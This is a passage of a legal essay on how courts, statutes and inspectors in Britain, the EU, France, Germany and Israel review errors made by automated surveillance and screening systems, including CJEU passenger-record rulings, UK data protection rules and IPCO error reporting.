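Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, recounts that from 2015 the British Home Office used software to sort visa applicants into three levels of risk, partly by nationality. Officials then examined some groups more closely than others. In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaign group, challenged the tool itself as discriminatory, rather than any particular refusal. The Home Office replied that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them", but stopped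 using it in August 2020, before a court could hear the case.

An intelligence agency could defend a flagging system in the same way. The defence is accurate but incomplete. Someone who checks one group of people more thoroughly will tend to find more wrong with them, so a tool that determines how closely people are checked can affect the decisions that follow.

In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached its statutory duty to consider equality when using facial recognition, because it had never done enough to find out whether the software was biased. The claimant did not have to prove that the software was biased or identify anyone it had wrongly matched. This is a promising way to challenge machine errors, because a lack of test results helps to establish the breach, whereas it would weaken a complaint about a single match. It depends, however, on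 finding a legal duty to check.

Australia's main judicial review statute, from 1977, lets people challenge conduct for the purpose of making a decision, as well as the decision. But courts have largely limited this to the procedure leading up to a decision, and most flags do not lead to one. The statute also excludes decisions made under the country's main intelligence and interception laws. Claimants can instead go to the High Court under the constitution, which allows the court to issue orders against officers of the Commonwealth and does not mention decisions. They would still need to identify an officer who had acted unlawfully.

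### British claims do not need a decision

British law has a much wider version of the conduct route. The Human Rights Act 1998 makes it unlawful for a public authority to "act" incompatibly with a right under the European Convention, whether or not anyone reached a conclusion, and it treats a failure to act as an act.

In 2015 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled in favour of Amnesty International because GCHQ had kept its e-mails past the time limit. The Tribunal could find a breach even though, as far as the published ruling shows, nobody had decided to keep them. On the *Pintarich* test, there would have been no decision to review.

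The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, which created the tribunal, takes the same approach. Besides human rights claims, it lets people complain about "conduct" by or on behalf of the intelligence services that they believe affected them, their property or their communications. If GCHQ installs a program that stores, labels or links an e-mail, the natural reading is that this is GCHQ's conduct. An agency would struggle to argue that the software acted on behalf of someone else.

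In a human rights claim, the tribunal decides whether the state interfered with the claimant's privacy. If it did, the agency has to show that the law allowed the interference and that it was proportionate. The tribunal can decide these questions from the rules and the logs, without knowing what an official took into account or anyone's reasons.

Even a false label may be lawful if the agency is allowed to scan and store the e-mail anyway. A wrong label that nobody acts on adds little to the interference, and the general justification for bulk interception may cover it. The claimant would do better to show that the agency broke a specific rule, such as a duty to test its labels or delete them after a certain time.

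### When a score becomes the decision

Since 1995, European data protection law has had a specific rule for decisions that people do not take. The current version, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises.

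Palmiotto objects that few systems work in the way Article 22 describes, because most advise or sort and a person makes the final decision. According to European guidelines, token human involvement is not enough to avoid the rule, because the person must have the authority and competence to change the result. Regulators and courts therefore look at factors such as staff training and chains of approval.

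In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a system that only advised, in case C-634/21 (*SCHUFA*, after the German credit agency involved). The agency scored how likely a person was to repay a loan, and a lender that received the score refused to lend. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though, on a literal view, the agency had decided nothing and the lender's decision was not automated.

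Its main reason was to avoid a gap in the law. The lender made the decision but did not know how the agency had arrived at the score, and the agency, which did know, would not have had to explain it unless the score itself counted as a decision. Palmiotto welcomes the ruling but expects the idea of a "determining role" to be harder to apply elsewhere, because the evidence that this lender had no real discretion was unusually clear.

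The same gap exists in an intelligence agency when a technical team builds a model and analysts act on its labels. By analogy with *SCHUFA*, a court could ask how often the analysts depart from the labels. Suppose an analyst receives 1,000 flagged messages a month. If she reports 990 of them, the label is in effect the decision to report, but if she reports 80 and dismisses the rest, she is making that decision herself. Even then, the model has determined whose messages she opens. Whether the label counts as the decision therefore depends on whether the court is reviewing the choice to report a message or the choice to open it.

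*SCHUFA* does not bind any intelligence agency directly. The GDPR does not apply to national security, which EU law leaves to the member states. British courts may take account of new rulings from the EU court but no longer have to follow them. A court would therefore adopt the reasoning in *SCHUFA* only if it found it persuasive.

### The British rules for intelligence services

Britain's rules on automated decisions by intelligence services are in Part 4 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*. Section 96 bars a service from making a decision "significantly affecting" someone entirely by automated processing, and any decision with legal effects counts as significant. The ban does not apply if the person consents, the decision concerns a contract with them, or the law requires or authorises the decision.

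If an intelligence service has lawful authority, the ban does not apply, but the service has other duties. Section 97, in the part of the Act headed *Intelligence services processing* (2018), requires it to tell the person about the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The person then has a month to ask the service to reconsider the decision or take a new one that is not wholly automated, and the service has a month to reply. On paper, this goes further than any court ruling on bulk interception, because the person learns of a particular output and can have someone look at it again.

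But another section of *Intelligence services processing* removes all these rights wherever national security requires it. A minister can sign a certificate that is conclusive evidence that an exemption is needed. The data protection regulator, the ICO, publishes one for MI5, the domestic security service, in *Section 111 Data Protection Act 2018 Certificate of the Secretary of State* (2024). People directly affected by a certificate can appeal against it. But in surveillance, an agency will nearly always have a good argument for the exemption, because telling someone about a match would reveal what the agency was looking for.

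From 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* narrowed the rule further. For most organisations and the police, the test is now whether there is "no meaningful human involvement" in a decision, and anyone applying it must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. For the intelligence services, a decision is entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision".

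The difference matters if a system shows an officer 400 names an hour, or one every nine seconds, each with a reject button that the officer never presses. If this happened in a police force, a court could well find no meaningful human involvement. In an intelligence service, the button alone may be enough to take the decision outside section 96, because the officer had an opportunity to reject the name. Parliament chose different words for the two cases, and a court would normally give them different meanings, though nine seconds is arguably too short to be a real opportunity.

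It is also unclear who must have the opportunity to influence a decision, and when. The better reading is probably that a person must be able to influence the particular decision, because the definition refers to "the decision-making process" for it. If it were enough for an engineer to set a threshold that affects every later result, hardly any system would be entirely automated, since somebody configures them all. No court appears to have ruled on the point.

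Police forces can withhold notice and other safeguards on grounds of national security, but only if they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The exemption for the intelligence services has no such condition.

### Whether a flag significantly affects anyone

Even without the exemption, section 96 covers only decisions that significantly affect a person. Part 4 does not fully define this phrase, but the European guidelines that Palmiotto summarises define similar words in the GDPR. Under those guidelines, the decision must have the potential to significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact, or at worst lead to exclusion or discrimination.

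In the earlier example of the e-mail from Marseille to Karachi, if the system flags the message and an analyst reads it for ten seconds, sees that it concerns a family farm and deletes it, the sender's circumstances have not changed. It would be hard to call that a significant effect on the sender, although a stranger has read a private message.

The case for a significant effect is stronger if the analyst dismisses the e-mail but the label stays. As long as the system keeps the label, it may raise the scores of the sender's later messages and of people who write to the sender. That could be a prolonged impact even if the sender never notices. If the label puts the sender on a list that leads to questioning at an airport, the effect is plainly significant, but by then an officer has usually had a chance to reject the label.

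This makes section 96 difficult to use against surveillance. While the process is entirely automated, its effects tend to be slight or hidden, and by the time they become serious, a person is usually involved. The strongest cases would fall between these two stages, where one machine relies on another's label for years before a person looks at it.

There is a good argument for a broader reading. The European Court of Human Rights has held that the interference with privacy grows as an agency moves from interception to examination. The flag moves a message from the first stage to the second, so it determines whether the sender suffers the more serious interference. On this view, a significant effect on a fundamental right should be enough, whether or not the person notices any change. The guidelines, which are not binding on British intelligence services, do not settle this. A court might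 equally reply that an interference can be real without being significant, as the same court concluded about messages that an agency intercepts and immediately discards.

Most wholly automated outcomes in bulk interception are favourable to the sender, because the system discards the message and nobody reads it. Palmiotto describes a similar pattern in the EU's planned travel authorisation system, which approves travellers automatically if it finds no match and refers the rest to an official. She notes that Article 22 probably covers favourable decisions too. But people have no reason to contest a favourable outcome, so false negatives would rarely lead to complaints even if every decision came with a notice.

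### Quarantine by text message

On 31 March 2020 the Israeli government authorised the Israel Security Agency (Shin Bet) to process phone data about people with the coronavirus and anyone who had been close to them. Lubell (2021) reported for Reuters that the agency compared infected people's locations with those of other phones nearby. People whom the agency identified as contacts received text messages ordering them into quarantine, according to Michigan Public (2021).

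This output had direct legal effect, because the agency's match between the positions of two phones led to an order that the recipient had to obey. Phone location is an imperfect guide to infection. If an infected person spent an evening in a flat, the system might also flag a neighbour on the other side of the wall or someone waiting in a car outside.

In *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (2020), which the Supreme Court of Israel decided on 26 April, the petitioners challenged the government's authorisation of the programme rather than the accuracy of any particular match. The government had relied on a clause in the agency's governing statute that let it give the agency additional tasks to protect essential national security interests. The court ruled that the government could not continue the programme without explicit authority from parliament (Chachko, 2020, *The Israeli Supreme Court Checks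 COVID-19 Electronic Surveillance*). By two votes to one, the judges also required a special procedure before the Health Ministry gave the agency identifying details of infected journalists, according to the Library of Congress (2020).

Parliament passed a law that summer, and the challenges continued. By December the agency's share of the tracing work had fallen from 40–60% to about 10%, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court limits Shin Bet coronavirus surveillance*. Ministers promised to use the tracking only for people who did not cooperate with human investigators. On 1 March 2021 the Supreme Court banned sweeping use of the tracking because it considered this a grave violation of civil liberties.

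Both rulings concerned the choice to deploy the system and the legal basis for it. The judges did not have to decide whether a text message was a "decision", or identify an official who had thought about the person receiving it. The rulings could stop or limit the programme, but they could not establish whether a particular recipient had been matched correctly.

The text message made that possible because recipients learned from it that the authorities believed they had been near a carrier, and they could compare this with where they had actually been. A woman who had spent the evening alone at home could object to the Health Ministry on that ground without a lawyer or any knowledge of how the software worked. The ministry could then check her account against the carrier's. People whom the system had missed got no message, so objections could reveal only false positives.

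The person who sent the e-mail to Karachi would be just as good a witness, since they know what the fertiliser was for. But the agency does not tell the sender about the label, and under Part 4 it will seldom have to.

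## 2020–2025: the rule that a person must re-examine what the machine flags

Under the British rules for intelligence services, it may be enough that someone had an opportunity to influence an automated result. But the EU's highest court, the CJEU, has held since 2017 that when a machine flags someone, an official must examine that person's case individually, without automation, before the authorities take any measure against them. Whether the flag itself counts as a decision then matters less, because the law requires a person to make one afterwards.

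### Airline bookings

Passenger name records are the details an airline holds about a booking, such as the route, payment method and contact number. The EU negotiated an agreement to send these records to Canada, whose authorities would analyse them by computer before each plane landed. The European Parliament asked the court, which answered in Opinion 1/15 of July 2017, whether the agreement was lawful.

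The French government and the European Commission conceded at the hearing that the analysis would sometimes be wrong, since it applied general models to unverified data. The Commission also reported that passenger data had helped the Canadian authorities arrest 178 people out of 28 million travellers in the year to March 2015, or about one in 157,000. When targets are that rare, even a good model will flag mostly harmless people, as in the worked example at the start.

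The CJEU accepted that Canada could screen every passenger under certain conditions. The models had to be specific and reliable enough to pick out people who might be under "reasonable suspicion" of terrorism or serious cross-border crime, and they could not discriminate. The databases had to be reliable and up to date. An official had to re-examine every positive result before Canada took any measure against the passenger. The EU and Canada also had to use statistics and international research to check periodically that the models still worked. The judges rejected the draft agreement for other reasons, including its provisions on sensitive data such as religion and health.

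The draft had already barred Canada from taking seriously harmful decisions "solely" on the basis of automated processing. The judges wrote that a measure must not rest "solely and decisively" on the machine's result, and they read the clause as requiring someone to re-examine each case. Without that requirement, an agency could have complied by having an officer sign a list.

### Telephone and internet records

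In October 2020 the court applied the same rule to intelligence work in *La Quadrature du Net*. French law let the government require telecoms companies to run automated analysis on their networks to detect connections that might reveal a terrorist threat.

The court held that EU law applies when a state makes companies process their customers' data. It rejected several governments' argument that it had no jurisdiction because EU law leaves national security to the member states. EU law does not apply when an agency intercepts traffic directly, without imposing any duty on a company. Much of the bulk interception described earlier may therefore fall outside the rule, depending on how the agency gets access to the cable.

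Where the rule applies, a government may order the analysis of everyone's traffic and location data only while it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The order must last no longer than strictly necessary, and a court, or an independent body whose decisions bind the government, must be able to review it. The court that set these limits also repeated its conditions that the criteria for the analysis be reliable and non-discriminatory, and that a person individually re-examine what the analysis flags.

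The EU court also gave an example of a measure that requires re-examination: collecting someone's traffic and location data in real time. It treated closer surveillance as an adverse measure in itself, so a person must review the case before surveillance intensifies, not only before an arrest. Under the British rule, it is doubtful whether closer surveillance "significantly affects" people who never notice it.

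The government must publish general information about the analysis. If it then identifies someone, it must notify that person once doing so would no longer endanger its work.

### How France records decisions around an algorithm

Article L. 851-3 of the Internal Security Code, which dates from 2015, governs the French technique. An independent commission, the CNCTR, supervises it together with the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court. The law requires human decisions before the software runs and after it finds something, but not about each connection the software examines.

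| Step | Who decides | What a reviewer can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the algorithm | The prime minister, after the CNCTR gives its opinion | The purpose, the technical scope and the detection criteria |
| Analysing connections | Nobody, because the software runs alone | The program and the data it has kept |
| Identifying the person behind a hit | The prime minister or a delegate, after another CNCTR opinion | The grounds for lifting anonymity |
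| Renewing the approval | The prime minister, after the CNCTR gives its opinion | The number of hits and an analysis of their relevance |
| Handling a complaint | The CNCTR, then the Conseil d'État | Secret files that the complainant cannot see |

Suppose the software flags a phone that called three numbers of interest and then went silent for eight hours. The agency does not yet know whose phone it is. Officials must ask for permission to identify the owner. If they get it, they can use the data for 60 days and must then destroy it, unless they find serious grounds confirming a threat.

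The anonymity protects the owner but makes the re-examination harder. If the owner is a nurse who called three patients and then worked a night shift, her name and job would probably clear her at once, but the official deciding whether to identify her has only the pattern the software found suspicious. The most useful human check therefore comes after the state has identified her, and identifying her is part of the intrusion the check is meant to prevent.

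The renewal step is the most unusual part of the design. The first approval lasts only two months, and to extend it the government must count the hits and assess how many were relevant. This gives the CNCTR an estimate of the algorithm's precision. The CNCTR can also examine each algorithm closely because there are few of them; the government had approved only three by the end of 2020.

At first the CNCTR could only advise. In April 2021 the Conseil d'État applied the EU ruling and held that advice alone was not enough. Parliament changed the law that July. If the prime minister now overrides the CNCTR, the Conseil d'État has 24 hours to rule, and the government must normally wait for its decision.

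A 2024 law extended the technique beyond terrorism, letting the agencies use it on a trial basis against foreign interference. In June 2025 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, struck down provisions that let the algorithms analyse full web addresses. A full address reveals much more than the fact of a connection. It can show that someone read an article about depression or searched for a divorce lawyer. Re-examining the hits would not solve this problem, because the software would already have analysed what everyone read.

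### Five out of six

Since 2018 an EU directive has required member states to screen passengers on flights into and out of the EU. A unit in each country checks bookings against databases and against criteria that officials have set in advance. If the software reports a hit, someone in the unit must review it before passing it to the police or another authority. The Belgian human rights group Ligue des droits humains challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive.

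The CJEU's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) contains one of the few official figures on how often such a system is wrong. When officials reviewed the people the software flagged in 2018 and 2019, they found that at least five out of six were false positives.

This is partly encouraging, because the officials were clearly not approving everything the machine flagged, and their checks kept most of the wrongly flagged people from being reported. But the figure depends on the officials' own judgement, so it cannot show whether the sixth person was really a threat or whether the officials cleared someone they should have reported.

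The rule applies to two kinds of hit. If a name matches a watch list, an official can compare the date of birth and passport number, and often settle the matter in a minute. If the software flags a passenger because he booked late and took an odd route, there is no second record to compare. The official has to decide how suspicious the behaviour is, which is much harder and easier to get wrong.

The judges thought the errors limited the system's suitability but did not make it unsuitable, since it had already identified some dangerous passengers. They added that its suitability "essentially depends" on the human check working properly. The legal case for screening everyone thus rests on the assumption that officials review hits properly.

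The court therefore set out in some detail how the check should work:

- The criteria must take account of facts in the passenger's favour as well as suspicious ones, and officials must review them regularly to reduce false positives.
- Staff need clear, objective standards for deciding whether a hit is sound, and they must record the review as well as the machine's analysis.
- They must not pass on a hit if the review leaves no reasonable suspicion, or if they have reason to believe the result is discriminatory.
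- If the reviewer and the machine disagree, the authorities must give preference to the reviewer's conclusion.

A passenger who suffers as a result must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, at least well enough to decide whether to sue. The authorities need not reveal the criteria themselves at that stage. If the case reaches a court, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs apply them. The passenger must be able to do the same, except where this would threaten state security. In an intelligence case, that exception could cover nearly everything, leaving the judges to test the software without help from the person it flagged.

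The directive also restricts how intelligence services use the data. Belgium had listed their monitoring work among the system's purposes, but the CJEU held that member states may process the records only to fight terrorism and serious crime.

### Systems that change their own criteria

The ruling also excludes "self-learning systems" that can change their criteria, or the weight given to each one, without human intervention or review. One reason is that the directive's text allows analysis against "pre-determined" criteria, and a criterion that the software creates later was not determined in advance.

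The judges' other reason, which matters more for judicial review, was that the opacity of artificial intelligence might make it impossible to understand why a program had produced a hit. An official could then not meaningfully re-examine the result, and the passenger could not effectively challenge it in court. On this view, the human check requires both a person with the authority to reject a hit and enough information about why the program produced it for that person to review it.

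How far the exclusion reaches is less clear. Suppose an agency trains a model on ten years of bookings, freezes it, tests it and gets a senior official to approve it. The model learned its criteria from data but can no longer change them. On a narrow reading, the criteria are now pre-determined and the agency may use the model. But the objection about opacity still applies, because the official who approved the model may have no idea why it flags one passenger and not another.

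The narrow reading fits the court's wording better, since the judges described systems that modify themselves without human review. But their reasons support the broad reading, because a fixed model with millions of parameters can be harder to explain than a simple one that adjusts three weights every night. An agency relying on the narrow reading would at least have to show how its staff could re-examine a hit without knowing what caused it.

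### Errors that nobody can trace

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court approached the same problem through the rights of the people whose data the software analyses. Its *Automated data analysis* (2023) concerned police laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg. Hamburg had not yet used the power its law granted. Hesse had bought the program Gotham from the American company Palantir in 2017 and renamed it hessenDATA. The program linked police databases that officers had previously searched one by one, and added telephone records and data from seized phones. About 2,100 people had access to it and used it in some 14,000 cases a year. In 12,000 of those, the police were trying to prevent crimes without having to show an identifiable danger.

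The court held that automated analysis is a separate interference with the rights of everyone whose data it uses, even though the police already held the data lawfully. It reasoned that linking large datasets can produce new knowledge about people, including something close to a full profile. The states could argue that the software only did faster what detectives had always done, and the court agreed that it was not unusual for police to combine what they knew.

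How serious the interference is depends partly on the method. It is mild if the software looks up a known name, more serious if it searches for statistical patterns without a particular suspect, and particularly serious if it rates how dangerous someone is. The court also considered the error rate, the risk of discrimination and the difficulty of tracing how the software reached its results. It warned that complex algorithms can be hard to scrutinise, and that legal protection and oversight become impossible if nobody can find and correct the errors.

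The Federal Constitutional Court cited the EU judges' reasoning on self-learning systems but did not ban such systems. Police may use them only with special procedural safeguards. The court added that a fixed program can also be too complex for its users to follow. Whether users can follow a program seems a better test than whether it learns, since a person wrongly flagged needs someone to be able to trace the mistake. The court did not decide what the safeguards should be, because the complainants had not argued that point in enough detail.

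The court held that police must give written reasons in each case for analysing particular datasets to prevent particular crimes, because oversight cannot work without them. At Hesse's earlier rate of analysis, police would have to write 12,000 explanations a year, and the court accepted that overseers could check a random selection. For complex software, the state may also have to monitor performance over time.

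The judges acknowledged, as they had about the BND's surveillance, that the people affected would hardly ever sue, so administrative courts never get to refine vague legal powers case by case. To compensate, the court required the authorities to set general criteria for the analysis, document them reliably and publish them. It struck down Hamburg's provision on crime prevention and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own. The GFF, a civil liberties organisation that supported the case, has two further complaints pending, one against police data analysis in Bavaria and the other against analysis under Hesse's rules.

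### Whether the reviewer corrects the machine

All these rulings assume that people can catch a machine's mistakes. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that called for human oversight and compared their assumptions with the research available at the time. Green concluded that the vast majority of studies show people cannot reliably do what these policies require. The promise of a human check can also make it easier for an agency to adopt a bad system, and lets it blame a junior employee when something goes wrong.

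Later research has not removed the doubt. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) summarises studies in which overseers missed errors, failed to intervene effectively or added mistakes and biases of their own. It cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024), which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to help where people alone were better than the AI.

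This may explain why reviewers rejected so many passenger hits. An official with a passport number has information that a crude name match doesn't use, so the official is the better judge. But when a model has analysed millions of connections and the analyst sees only a score and a few supporting details, the analyst has less information than the model and little reason to disagree with its result. Most of the experiments did not involve intelligence analysts, though, and trained staff with enough time might do better.

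Gaube and colleagues say oversight can work if the errors are detectable, the overseer has the skill to recognise them, and intervening makes a difference. Otherwise, they warn, people may be responsible for preventing harm without having the means to do so.

A reviewer's carelessness can also be hard to see in the statistics. Suppose the software flags 600 people, of whom 100 are real threats. A careful reviewer rejects 95% of the wrong flags, while a hurried one rejects 70%. Both reject 5% of the correct ones.

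| | Careful reviewer | Hurried reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags rejected | 475 of 500 | 350 of 500 |
| Correct flags rejected | 5 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| People passed on to the authorities | 120 | 245 |
| Share of those people who are harmless | 21% | 61% |
| Share of all flags rejected | 80% | 59% |

The software has not changed, but reviewers have passed on six times as many harmless people. An agency that measured the software by the share of flags its reviewers rejected would report that false positives had fallen from 80% to 59%, and a court might well conclude from those figures that the system had improved. To detect the problem, the agency could ask a second person to review a sample of flags without seeing the first reviewer's answer, or mix in some flags that it already knows to be wrong.

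Even a careful reviewer will have trouble noticing a bias that runs through the whole system. Adensamer and Klausner (2021), in *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, call this "wholesale bias", as opposed to the "retail bias" of one official. In their example, a biased caseworker handles about 3,000 people a year, whereas a biased program used throughout the organisation could affect 900,000. Each reviewer sees a few of the hits, all of which may look reasonable. The pattern appears only when someone compares all the hits, which is a task for an inspector with access to the whole system.

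Judges can also defer to data. Bachmaier (2026), in *Rethinking Procedural Safeguards in the Digital Age*, discusses the case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya, whom Turkish courts convicted of belonging to a terrorist organisation. The decisive evidence was that he had used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app, and his lawyers could not effectively challenge the data. Several people had examined his case, but they treated this indicator as proof. The European Court of Human Rights found that the trial had been unfair.

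In 2024 the EU court ruled in a case about EncroChat, an encrypted phone network that French investigators had hacked. It held that a trial court must exclude evidence that is likely to dominate the outcome if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively. The ruling strengthened the position of defendants, but Bachmaier points out that analysis of bulk data can make someone a "person of interest" long before any prosecution, usually without any of the safeguards that suspects have.

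Green proposes moving the main check earlier instead. An agency would have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. It could not start until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. Secret services could hardly publish everything, but a body like the CNCTR could demand the same evidence in private. The French system already requires approval of the algorithm, so also requiring test results on the officials who check its hits would be a modest step.

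### The people nobody re-examines

The duty to re-examine produces a recorded decision only when the machine flags someone. *Ligue des droits humains* mentions false negatives only briefly, as a possible limit on the system's usefulness. The regular review of the criteria must reduce false positives, but the court set no duty to look for false negatives.

There are good reasons to limit the duty of re-examination to people the software flags. Those it ignores have usually benefited, and re-examining them would require officials to go through everyone's bookings. The CJEU allows the authorities to return to a passenger after the first screening only if new circumstances justify it. French algorithms may not keep data that fails to meet their criteria. Both rules protect innocent people but make it hard to discover whom the software should have flagged.

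The duty to re-examine flagged messages also gives agencies a reason to accept more misses. In the earlier example, the machine flagged 10,899 messages, which would take about 1,800 hours to re-examine at ten minutes each. An agency without enough staff could raise the threshold for flagging until the number of hits became manageable. More of the relevant messages would then go unflagged, and nobody would have made a recorded decision to ignore them.

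When a filter misses something it should remove, that failure may itself be the violation. For example, if software meant to remove calls between lawyers and clients fails to recognise one, it does not flag the call, so the duty to re-examine hits does not protect the lawyer or the client.

The performance monitoring that the German court suggested could reveal some of what the software misses. Without reading anyone's messages, testers could insert fictitious bookings or calls that the software should flag and count how many it misses. This would not show how the software handles kinds of cases the testers had not thought of.

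## 2019–2026: how inspectors and tribunals review machine errors after the fact

Testers need access to an agency's computers to count what a surveillance system misses. In Britain, the outsiders with that access are mostly inspectors rather than judges. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* replaced much of the law that applied when GCHQ kept Amnesty's e-mails too long, and it created an Investigatory Powers Commissioner to lead the inspectors. Sir Brian Leveson, a senior judge, has held the post and headed the oversight body, IPCO, since 2019. People who suspect unlawful surveillance can still complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal.

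### Whether software can "examine" a message

The Act's strictest controls on bulk interception apply when an agency selects material for examination. Section 263 defines examination as material being "read, looked at or listened to" by the persons to whom it becomes available under the warrant. The phrase comes from the previous statute, passed in 2000, which *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* quotes. In its ordinary meaning, the definition does not cover software that scans or scores a message, because software is not a person.

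The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* allows an agency to select material "only so far as is necessary for the operational purposes specified in the warrant". This rule covers the content of messages and the data about them. Content must also meet further conditions, which mainly protect people in the British Islands. Much automated analysis uses only data about messages, so those conditions do not apply to it.

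If a model's ranking determines which e-mails an analyst opens, the agency is using the model to select material for examination, so the rules on selection apply and someone must give reasons for looking at that material. But if a program links years of phone records into a map of someone's friendships and nobody looks at the map, then on the natural reading nobody has selected anything for examination, and nobody has to record why that person's map was necessary. The agency still needs a warrant that covers the analysis, and it must respect human rights and the limits on copying and keeping data.

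Machine-written summaries are harder to classify. If an analyst asks a language model to summarise 200 intercepted e-mails and reads only the one-page summary, she should probably be treated as having read parts of all 200, since the summary contains what their authors wrote. The agency could argue that she has examined only one page. The rules on destroying data support the first view because they cover summaries as well as copies, but only summaries that people can identify as the product of interception. A one-word label in a database may not qualify. No published ruling appears to have settled either point.

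Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concludes that the Act leaves "serious gaps" where agencies use AI. The friendship map is a good example of such a gap, although the rules on warrants and retention narrow it.

### When a mistake counts as an error

Section 231, in *Part 8 Oversight arrangements*, sets two conditions for a "relevant error". A public authority must have failed to comply with a legal requirement that a Judicial Commissioner can review, and a code of practice must list that kind of failure. The 2018 interception code lists failures such as keeping material that the agency no longer needs and breaching the Act's restrictions on using material, including those on selection for examination.

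The agencies report most errors themselves, and inspectors find others during their visits. Under the 2018 code, an agency must report a relevant error to the Commissioner as soon as it reasonably can. It has at most ten working days, counted from the point when its own internal checks establish that the error happened. The ten days do not start when the software fails or when someone first suspects a fault, though the agency must later disclose when it first thought there might be an error.

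The Commissioner must tell the person affected if the error is serious and it is in the public interest for them to know. An error is serious only if it caused the person "significant prejudice or harm", and a breach of human rights is not enough by itself. The Commissioner must ask the agency for its views before deciding. If he tells someone, he must explain any right to go to the tribunal and give them enough detail to use it, as far as secrecy allows. He may not tell people about relevant errors in any other circumstances.

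Amnesty learned that GCHQ had kept its emails too long because it had complained, and under this rule he probably could not have told Amnesty about the breach, since the tribunal found in 2015 that it had caused Amnesty no material harm.

In November 2023, a man named Horsfall asked the Investigatory Powers Commissioner whether anyone had reported errors in the way the prison service or the Ministry of Justice disclosed information to Merseyside Police about calls between him and his lawyers. According to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), the office would neither confirm nor deny that any errors had been reported. Horsfall applied for judicial review, but the court refused permission, first on paper and then after a hearing, because he could not show that the answer was irrational or unlawful.

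A high threshold for telling people about errors keeps most machine errors from the people best placed to recognise them, because a false label in a database rarely does visible harm until someone acts on it. There is still a reasonable case for the threshold, since telling people about every mistyped digit would alarm many who had suffered nothing and could reveal investigations.

### Five travellers and an unusual app

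In October 2026 IPCO disclosed a machine-related failure that had harmed people. *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026) cites IPCO's annual report for 2025, which said GCHQ had wrongly linked phone numbers or online accounts to terrorism "in a small number of cases". On five occasions, officers stopped and detained people at ports or airports, downloaded data from their devices and took their biometrics. None of the people GCHQ had misidentified was involved in terrorism.

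GCHQ had been doing target discovery, which means searching for previously unknown people, typically in communications data. Its method was unreliable for one internet application that worked in an unusual way and that IPCO did not name. Martin suggests that the application may have sent traffic through other users' devices. For example, if a suspect's data passed through a stranger's laptop, the suspect and the stranger might appear to be in contact.

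IPCO concluded that GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem and had acted as soon as it learned of it. IPCO called the effect on the people concerned regrettable, but added that "intelligence can sometimes simply be wrong". This suggests that it regarded the error as a wrong conclusion rather than a failure to follow the rules. The annual report counted four serious errors across all the authorities in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026). Press accounts do not make clear whether the misidentifications were among them.

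The statute makes this distinction possible because it defines an error as an agency's breach of duty, regardless of whether the result was false.

| What goes wrong | Is it a relevant error? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An officer mistypes a number and obtains a stranger's phone records | Yes | The authority obtained the wrong person's data |
| An agency keeps intercepted e-mails longer than it needs them | Yes | The code lists this failure |
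| An analyst opens a message for a purpose outside the warrant | Yes | The Act restricts selection for examination |
| A phone company's software returns the wrong records | No | The company is not a public authority |
| A model, used as authorised, labels a farmer's e-mail "procurement" | Probably not | The agency broke no rule |

A mistyped digit may count as an error even if someone notices it within a minute, while a flawed method that leads to the detention of innocent people may not.

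Treating every false positive as an error would be unworkable. The machine in the earlier example wrongly flagged 9,999 messages in one run, and IPCO could not usefully investigate each one. Investigators also have to follow leads that turn out to be wrong, and a detective who questions a suspect's neighbour has not broken a rule just because the neighbour is innocent.

Whether a machine error counts as a relevant error may depend on what the agency knew. If GCHQ had discovered in March that its method failed for this application but had kept using it until June, it would be hard to argue that the searches in April and May were necessary and proportionate. Breaking that requirement would be a relevant error. Judge Bates reasoned similarly in 2011 when he held that the NSA could no longer call its collection of domestic messages accidental once it knew that its equipment would collect them.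 But under this approach, an agency that tests its software thoroughly may commit more legal errors than one that never tests it.

A duty to test would remove that incentive. Ministers could put this duty in a code of practice and list failure to test as a relevant error. The Act already requires the Commissioner to keep the definition of a relevant error under review. The traveller's complaint would then raise the specific question of whether GCHQ had checked its method against different kinds of application before it passed on names.

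People were involved in the port stops, but that may not have helped. Officers' main counter-terrorism power at ports, in Schedule 7 to the Terrorism Act 2000, lets them stop a person without suspicion. If they used it here, they did not need grounds that another official or a court could have compared with GCHQ's evidence.

### What the error figures measure

The three intelligence agencies reported 333 errors in 2024, up from 222 the year before. IPCO judged that none was serious or indicated a systemic failure.

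The largest increase was at MI5, where errors in the use of bulk personal datasets (large collections of information mostly about people of no intelligence interest) rose from 43 to 113. MI5 had begun stricter audits of the reasons staff recorded for searching these datasets. Most of the errors were typing mistakes in a person's details, phone number or account. GCHQ's errors in bulk interception and bulk hacking rose from 38 to 75, which IPCO attributed to internal reviews and better reporting by staff.

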